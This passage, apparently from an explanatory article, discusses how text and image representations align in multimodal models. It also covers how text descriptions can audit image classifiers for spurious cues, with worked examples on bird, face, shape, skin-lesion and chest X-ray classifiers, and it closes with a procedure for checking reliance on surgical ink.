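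Even if a direction transfers, that also doesn't mean that a model reading text represents what the picture would show. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models either code that draws rectangles and trapeziums or the finished drawing, and had them count the shapes. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the drawing. With only the code, they did no better than the text-only models they were based on, and probes detected no more visual structure in their activations.

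### Turning words into pictures, layer by layer

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* uses a different test, which changes the image instead of the activations. For each of more than 100 concepts in Gemma 3 4B, it works as follows:

1. Compute the text direction for a word, such as "Jupiter", at one layer.
2. Start with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjust it until its activations at that layer point in a similar direction.
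3. Show the finished image to another model, GPT-5, and see whether it recognises the concept.

Optimisation can easily find patterns that affect only one model and look like noise to any other. To discourage this, the method builds the image from coarse and fine components and adds random shifts and noise. If GPT-5 then recognises what the image shows, that is evidence that the text direction contained visual information.

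At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20, then partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. Recognition of famous people and nationalities failed at every layer.

These rates come from questions that named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?" Without that hint, only animals were reliably recognisable. The hint helps most when a category is small. With four seasons, always naming the same season would be right 25% of the time, so a rate of 70% is less impressive than it seems.

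Words and images may still correspond in the middle layers despite the drop there. In Gemma's middle layers, the directions for "apple" and "orange" were more similar to white noise than to photographs of either fruit, so making an image more similar to the text direction could make it less like the fruit. InternVL 3 8B showed no middle-layer drop when tested on animals. A failed image is also generally weak evidence against a correspondence, because the optimisation may have missed an image that would have worked.

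Some of the images contained written words instead of the object, so a text direction can match a picture of the word as early as layer 1. CLIP also confuses written words with the objects they name.

A model can align images with text in early layers but not use the image until later. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that PaliGemma, another model that answers questions about images, attends little to image tokens until its last few layers. Replacing the image activations in late layers with those from early layers hardly changed the output, while doing the same for text changed it enormously. In this small study, the early image activations already contained most of the information the late layers used. An analyst could therefore find a good match between a word and an image at a layer where steering has a quite different effect.

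### Why a vector that steers may not be the one the model uses

The best layer for detecting a concept can differ from the best layer for changing it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared these layers in three models that process text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion probes trained on sounds or images and tested on text were most accurate at the final layer. Adding the "joy" vector there raised the measured probability of joy in the model's writing by only 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding the "joy" vector at four earlier layers raised that probability by 0.55.

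That ratio exaggerates the difference between layers because it compares four injections with one. At a single earlier layer, the increase was 0.15, about seven times the effect at the final layer, but with 30 prompts the confidence interval narrowly included zero. The best layers for detection also varied across the three models, while steering worked best between about half and three quarters of the way through each. Detection accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to steer, even if the exact size of the penalty is uncertain.

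A single direction can also pass tests of both detection and steering without being part of the model's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how, using a network with three hidden activations. A version with simple numbers looks like this:

| Activation | Without the concept | With the concept | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
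| Second | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The concept affects the network's output only through the third activation. The direction (1, 1, 0) leaves out that activation, but it detects the concept perfectly because the first activation changes with the concept. Adding the direction also changes the output, because the second activation has a weight of 2. However, the first activation has no effect on the output, and the second never changes on normal inputs.

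Such illusions can be large in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which intervening along one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8%. When part of a layer has a much bigger effect than all of it, the intervention is probably producing something the model doesn't normally do. The risk seems lower for the steering vectors in this section, because they are averages of differences between examples, not directions optimised to change the output. Researchers also added them to the main stream of activations, where the earlier experiment suggested that such illusions are less likely. High steering strengths could still activate dormant pathways.

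Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model normally uses it, because removal adds nothing new to the activations. When Xing and colleagues removed the space spanned by the six emotion vectors, the models became much worse at recognising emotions, more so than after removing a random space of the same size. This shows that emotion recognition depends on that space, but not that the models use the "happiness" vector in particular to recognise a happy face, because all six vectors were removed together.

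## Auditing models through language

An auditor usually wants to know which images a model will get wrong, a more practical question than whether the model uses a particular direction. Answering it normally takes labelled photos of every situation that matters, including rare ones. Describing these situations in text is a shortcut, because writing "a photo of an albatross in a bamboo forest" is much easier than finding such a photo.

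### Feeding sentences to an image classifier

A classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings accepts any vector with the right number of coordinates, so an auditor can give it a text embedding instead. Zhang and colleagues used this to predict failures without test images:

1. List attributes that matter for the task, such as bird species and places.
2. Write a sentence for every combination. With 200 species and four places, that makes 800 sentences.
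3. Embed the sentences with CLIP's text encoder and run the image classifier on them.
4. For each group, such as waterbirds on land, average the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. A low average predicts failure on photos of that group.

This works only if the classifier treats a caption much like its image, as it does under the conditions of the transfer proposition.

The same sentences can show which attributes influence the classifier. Zhang and colleagues used the Shapley value, which is the average change in a class's probability when an attribute is added, taken over all combinations of the other attributes. Suppose adding "ocean" to a plain bird sentence raises the probability of "waterbird" from 0.50 to 0.90, and adding it to an albatross sentence raises it from 0.80 to 0.95. With only these two attributes, the Shapley value of "ocean" is the average of 0.40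 and 0.15, or 0.275. In their actual test, "ocean" scored 0.31 and "bamboo forest" scored −0.19, although a bird's surroundings should not affect its classification.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with built-in faults. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training photos showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. In FairFace, the task was to classify gender, and the training faces matched the racial makeup of Montana, so only 0.3% were Black. In a set of coloured shapes, the classifier saw only orange triangles and green squares during training.

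Across groups, the rank correlation between text-predicted and real performance was 0.65 for birds, 0.56 for faces and 0.70 for shapes. If both kinds of score were roughly normally distributed, the text predictions would rank two randomly chosen groups correctly about 73% of the time for birds, 70% for faces and 75% for shapes, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions are good enough to decide which photos to collect first, but not to replace the photos. These results come from a small 2021 CLIP model, so newer models may do better or worse.

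### How much the wording matters

The correlations depended heavily on how Zhang and colleagues wrote and scored the sentences. In the first four rows below, each row after the first adds one change to the row above it.

| Input | Birds | Faces | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain text per group, marked right or wrong | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Scored by the probability of the right answer | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
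| Rewritten as a more natural phrase | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Averaged over 80 templates | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| For comparison: 20 generated images per group | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

For faces, the plain text listed an age, a race and a gender, separated by commas. It was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.08. Scoring by probability raised the correlation to 0.21, and changing the list to "a photo of a" followed by the same attributes raised it to 0.57. So most of the improvement came from the wording.

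Scoring by probability likely helped because the face texts contain the answer. A classifier that reads "woman" will nearly always output "female", whatever the race or age, so its accuracy hardly differs between groups, though its confidence still can.

Zhang and colleagues needed real photos to compute the correlations, so an auditor with no images couldn't have known which wording to trust. As a precaution, an auditor can repeat the audit with several wordings and treat any group whose rank changes a lot as unresolved. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the wordings may all share the same misleading association.

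### One success and one false alarm

These are the predictions for some of the groups that Zhang and colleagues highlight, with the classifier's accuracy on real images:

| Group | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 0.326 | 0.323 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| Black faces | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| Green triangles | 0.164 | 0.062 |
| Orange squares | 0.299 | 0.034 |
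| Pink triangles | 0.504 | 0.986 |
| Red triangles | 0.565 | 0.995 |

The prediction for waterbirds on land was almost exact. Further training on sentences about the failing groups also helped repair the fault, raising accuracy from 32 to 56% on photos of waterbirds on land and from 65 to 83% on photos of landbirds on water. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (Kim, Bae and Kim, 2025) used further training on text to improve image classifiers rather than audit them. Descriptions written by a language model raised the classifiers' accuracy by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points on nine datasets.

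The accuracy predicted from text for pink triangles was only about half, but the classifier got nearly all of them right. Zhang and colleagues still count pink triangles as a correctly identified error group because the training data contained no pink. That is a reason to suspect a fault, but the classifier's accuracy on the images shows that there wasn't one.

In the other rows, the classifier got 94% of green triangles and 97% of orange squares wrong, which suggests it was relying almost entirely on colour. If it also got pink triangles right because of their colour, it must have treated pink like orange. It would then mistake pink squares for triangles, and the audit would have named the right colour but the wrong shape.

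The two columns may also measure different things. The best version of the method averages probabilities, and a classifier that gave every pink triangle a 0.51 probability of being a triangle would average 0.51 but have 100% accuracy. The match to within 0.003 for waterbirds on land is therefore partly luck. The text predictions are better treated as a ranking than as estimates of accuracy.

### Audits that don't start from a fixed list

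Zhang and colleagues used the attributes that came with each dataset, including the ones behind the built-in faults, so their results don't show whether an auditor would have thought of those attributes. Later methods get candidate attributes from language models, captions or the audited model's own features.

In *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to suggest attributes. They also trained a small network to convert CLIP embeddings into the features of an ordinary image classifier, so they could audit models not built on CLIP. For a classifier that recognised blond hair poorly in men, the audit flagged "man" and "beard", but also "blue" and "grin". They say the extra words could be new biases or noise, and that some of the output needs manual filtering. They don't report what share of the flagged words corresponded to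 real faults.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in image search. An image-captioning model describes every photo in a collection, and a language model extracts the things each caption mentions. The method compares how often each thing appears in the top results for a query with how often it appears in the whole collection. For the query "person" on a set of faces, the model AIMv2 over-represented Asian women by 19 percentage points.

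Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of faces. Of 15 associations found in CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 models, 14 again had the same direction. Many were much weaker, and only about half still met the five-point minimum they had used to select them. In CLIP, the association involving shirts fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select the largest effects in one dataset and remeasure them in another.

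Captions contain errors too. Let α be the probability that a caption mentions a smile when there is one, and β the probability that it mentions one when there isn't. Parent and colleagues show that the expected observed difference in frequency is then

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

so the direction is right whenever α is larger than β. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, and smiles appear in 30% of all photos but 50% of the top results. Captions will mention smiles in 31% and 45% of them, a difference of 14 points instead of 20.

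The proof assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. If smiles were equally common in both, at 30%, but β rose to 0.3 among the top results, captions would again mention smiles in 45% of them. The auditor would see the same 14-point difference even though smiles were no more common in the top results. This could happen if the captioning model and the audited model share an association, such as between friendly-looking clothes and smiling. Parent and colleagues got similar results with three captioning models, so an error peculiar to one of them is a less likely explanation.

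*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* presents a method that compares a classifier's neurons with two lists of phrases, one of valid concepts for a class and one of suspected false cues. The method, SemanticLens, also measures how much each neuron contributes to the class. A person then inspects the neurons that match neither list better than an empty prompt. For the ImageNet class "ox", these neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, none of which the original labels covered.

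The follow-up test used generated pictures without an ox. Pictures of only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person were easy to tell apart from real ox photos by their "ox" scores. When one picture combined all three, "ox" was among the classifier's top five predictions more than half the time, an effect that testing each cue separately would have mostly missed.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search further by using links between features inside a vision transformer, and gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds. Such examples show that an audit can find false cues, but they don't show how often its warnings are wrong.

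### Audits of medical models

Medical images often contain traces of what doctors already suspected. In a very rough count of skin photographs, *Interpretations are useful* (2019) found some kind of ruler in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones. If half of the images were cancerous, an image with a ruler would have a 72% chance of being cancerous. The networks in that study learned to use this correlation.

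SemanticLens found neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin in a melanoma classifier. To test them, it cut rulers and plasters out of real photos, pasted them into clean ones, and tinted other photos red. Removing 40 of the layer's 512 neurons, all linked to false cues, made the classifier only slightly less sensitive to the artefacts. Other neurons must have carried much of the same information without matching the words well enough to be selected. Retraining with artefacts pasted in at random reduced the sensitivity much more.

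Adding a red tint lowered the classifier's accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%, even with the neurons removed. This is puzzling because, by the neurons' measured contributions, red skin counted towards "not melanoma", so the tint should have helped the classifier on these lesions. The intervention confirms that the classifier is sensitive to redness, but not that the neurons' contributions explain how.

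In 2025, Dreyer and colleagues found a similar cue in a linear classifier trained on embeddings from a CLIP model for skin images. Two of its most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. Making photos redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so redness pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", as the features suggested. The two features accounted for only 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average, so a small average contribution does not guarantee a small effect. After Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier with random variation along the redness direction, making photos redder lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

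They also compared text-derived directions with classifiers trained on image embeddings, using more than 220 failure cases. The text-derived directions were less affected by accidental correlations in a dataset, so an audit that uses them can avoid some of the audited model's errors. However, they did worse on words with several meanings and on images containing printed text, which can introduce new errors into the audit.

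*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) audited a classifier that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. The method subtracted the average embedding of the cases the classifier missed from the average of the cases it detected, then retrieved the 100 sentences from radiology reports closest to the difference. Given only these sentences, the language model GPT-4o suggested that the classifier relied on chest tubes. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a tube is a sign that the patient has already been diagnosed.

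To check this, Ghosh and colleagues divided the X-rays by their similarity to sentences about chest tubes. The classifier detected about 98% of the cases with high similarity and 31% of those with low similarity. But this check is partly circular because the sentences came from the direction that separates detected cases from missed ones. X-rays with low similarity to them are therefore more likely to be missed cases, whatever the sentences are about.

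Another result in the same paper suggests that the classifier does rely on chest tubes, but less than the text-defined groups implied. On pneumothorax patients without tubes, the standard classifier scored 60.3%, about twice its 31% score in the text-defined group. After Ghosh and colleagues rebalanced the training data using labels assigned by text, the score rose to 76.2%.

Their audit of a breast cancer classifier avoided the circularity. GPT-4o read the patients' records instead of retrieved sentences and suggested that age mattered. Based on the patients' recorded ages, accuracy differed by 19.5% between those aged 70 or over and younger patients.

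### Three errors and what they cost

The most basic error is failing to name a concept the model relies on. Some cues, such as a texture or an object's orientation, are hard to put into words, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Others are easy to name but hard to think of, such as palm trees as a cue for "ox". The omission is dangerous because no score looks wrong, so the fault appears only when the model fails in use. The best protection is to look through misclassified images and unnamed features. Captions help less because a captioning model also leaves things out.

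An auditor can also name the right concept and still fail to detect it. The text direction may be inaccurate because captions rarely mention the concept, or the map from CLIP to the audited model may not preserve it. This can be worse than never naming the concept, because the report will then list it as checked. A hospital that reads "no reliance on surgical ink found" has less reason to run its own test.

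A false alarm, such as the one for pink triangles, wastes time and money because someone has to collect images and may retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it. People also learn to ignore an audit that repeatedly raises false alarms. But this error is the easiest to correct, because the warning specifies which images to collect.

A confirmed fault is stronger evidence than a clean result because it takes only one good test on images to establish. A clean result depends on the list being complete and on every direction being accurate. Suppose that 20% of the concepts on an auditor's list really do affect the model wrongly, and that the audit flags 60% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, but they show the difference:

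| Audit result | Chance of a real fault |
|---|---|
| Before the audit | 20% |
| Flagged | 60% |
| Not flagged | 10% |

A flag triples the chance of a fault, which an image test can then confirm or rule out, but a clean result only halves that chance. If 50 concepts came back clean, about five would still be real faults, and the audit would not show which ones. It also provides no evidence about concepts that aren't on the list.

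### Checking one concept: surgical marker on skin

Surgeons and dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) cites earlier work in which a network rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when there was ink next to them. "Skin markings" was also on the SemanticLens list of suspected cues. If a text-based audit of a new melanoma classifier flags or clears "surgical marker on skin", the auditor can check the result as follows.

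The auditor should write several unambiguous phrases, such as "a mole with purple pen lines drawn around it", and settle on them before seeing any results. "Marker" alone can mean a pen or a biological marker, and "skin markings" could describe a tattoo or the skin's natural pattern. The direction is the average embedding of the chosen phrases minus that of the same phrases with no mention of ink. An image-text model trained on skin photographs is a better source of these embeddings than ordinary CLIP, which was probably trained on few such pictures.

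**The auditor labels images with and without ink.** A reasonable start is 400 photos, 100 for each combination of ink or no ink and melanoma or harmless mole. The balance matters because doctors mark suspicious lesions more often. If 80% of the inked photos and 20% of the clean ones showed melanomas, a score that detected only melanoma would still rank a random inked photo above a random clean one 80% of the time, counting ties as half. Within each diagnosis, it would do so 50% of the time. The auditor should therefore measure ink detection separately for melanomas and harmless moles.

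An auditor can test the concept score by matching each inked photo with a clean one. The best pairs show the same lesion under the same light, just before and just after someone draws on the skin. If no such pairs exist, the auditor can edit out the ink without touching the lesion. Because editing may leave its own traces, the auditor should also use the same tool to repair a patch of clean skin in photos without ink. The concept score should fall when the ink is removed and hardly change after this control edit.

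An auditor can estimate how well a meaningless direction would do by running a few hundred unrelated phrases of the same form, such as "a mole with a teapot next to it", through the same procedure. If the audit chose its phrases by their similarity to the model's errors, as in the chest X-ray study, the auditor should choose the control phrases in the same way, or the comparison will favour the flagged concept. "Ruler", "bruise" and "purple" are useful additions because a direction that responds equally to them isn't specific to ink. An auditor who tests 50 harmless concepts and flags any that beat 95% of the random phrases should still expect two or three false alarms.

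Auditors can also learn an ink direction from half of the labelled photos, then test both it and the text-derived direction on the other half. If the image-derived direction detects ink well and the text-derived one doesn't, the classifier represents ink but the text-derived direction fails to capture it. Low similarity between the two directions is not enough to conclude this. Comparing two image-derived directions learned from separate sets of photos shows how much similarity to expect.

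The tests so far don't show whether ink affects the diagnosis. To find out, the auditor pastes ink from real photos onto clean skin, removes it from inked photos, and records how the predicted probability of melanoma changes. Pasting a skin-coloured line of the same shape controls for the effect of pasting itself. The auditor should report results for melanomas and harmless moles separately, as in the redness test, because a cue that raises accuracy on one can lower it on the other. Some photos should include both ink and a ruler, since the two may have little effect separately but a large effect together.

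The combination of results tells the auditor what kind of error, if any, the audit made:

| Text direction detects ink | Image-derived direction detects ink | Ink changes the diagnosis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A real fault, and the phrase can help find affected photos |
| No | Yes | Yes | A real fault that the words missed |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model represents ink but doesn't seem to rely on it, so a reported fault was a false alarm |
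| No | No | Yes | A real fault that neither direction captures |

If there is time for only one test, it should be adding and removing the ink, because that measures the fault directly and doesn't depend on any direction. Even if ink changes the diagnosis for none of 100 harmless moles, it could still do so for up to about 3% of similar moles, and a different pen, camera or skin tone would need its own test.
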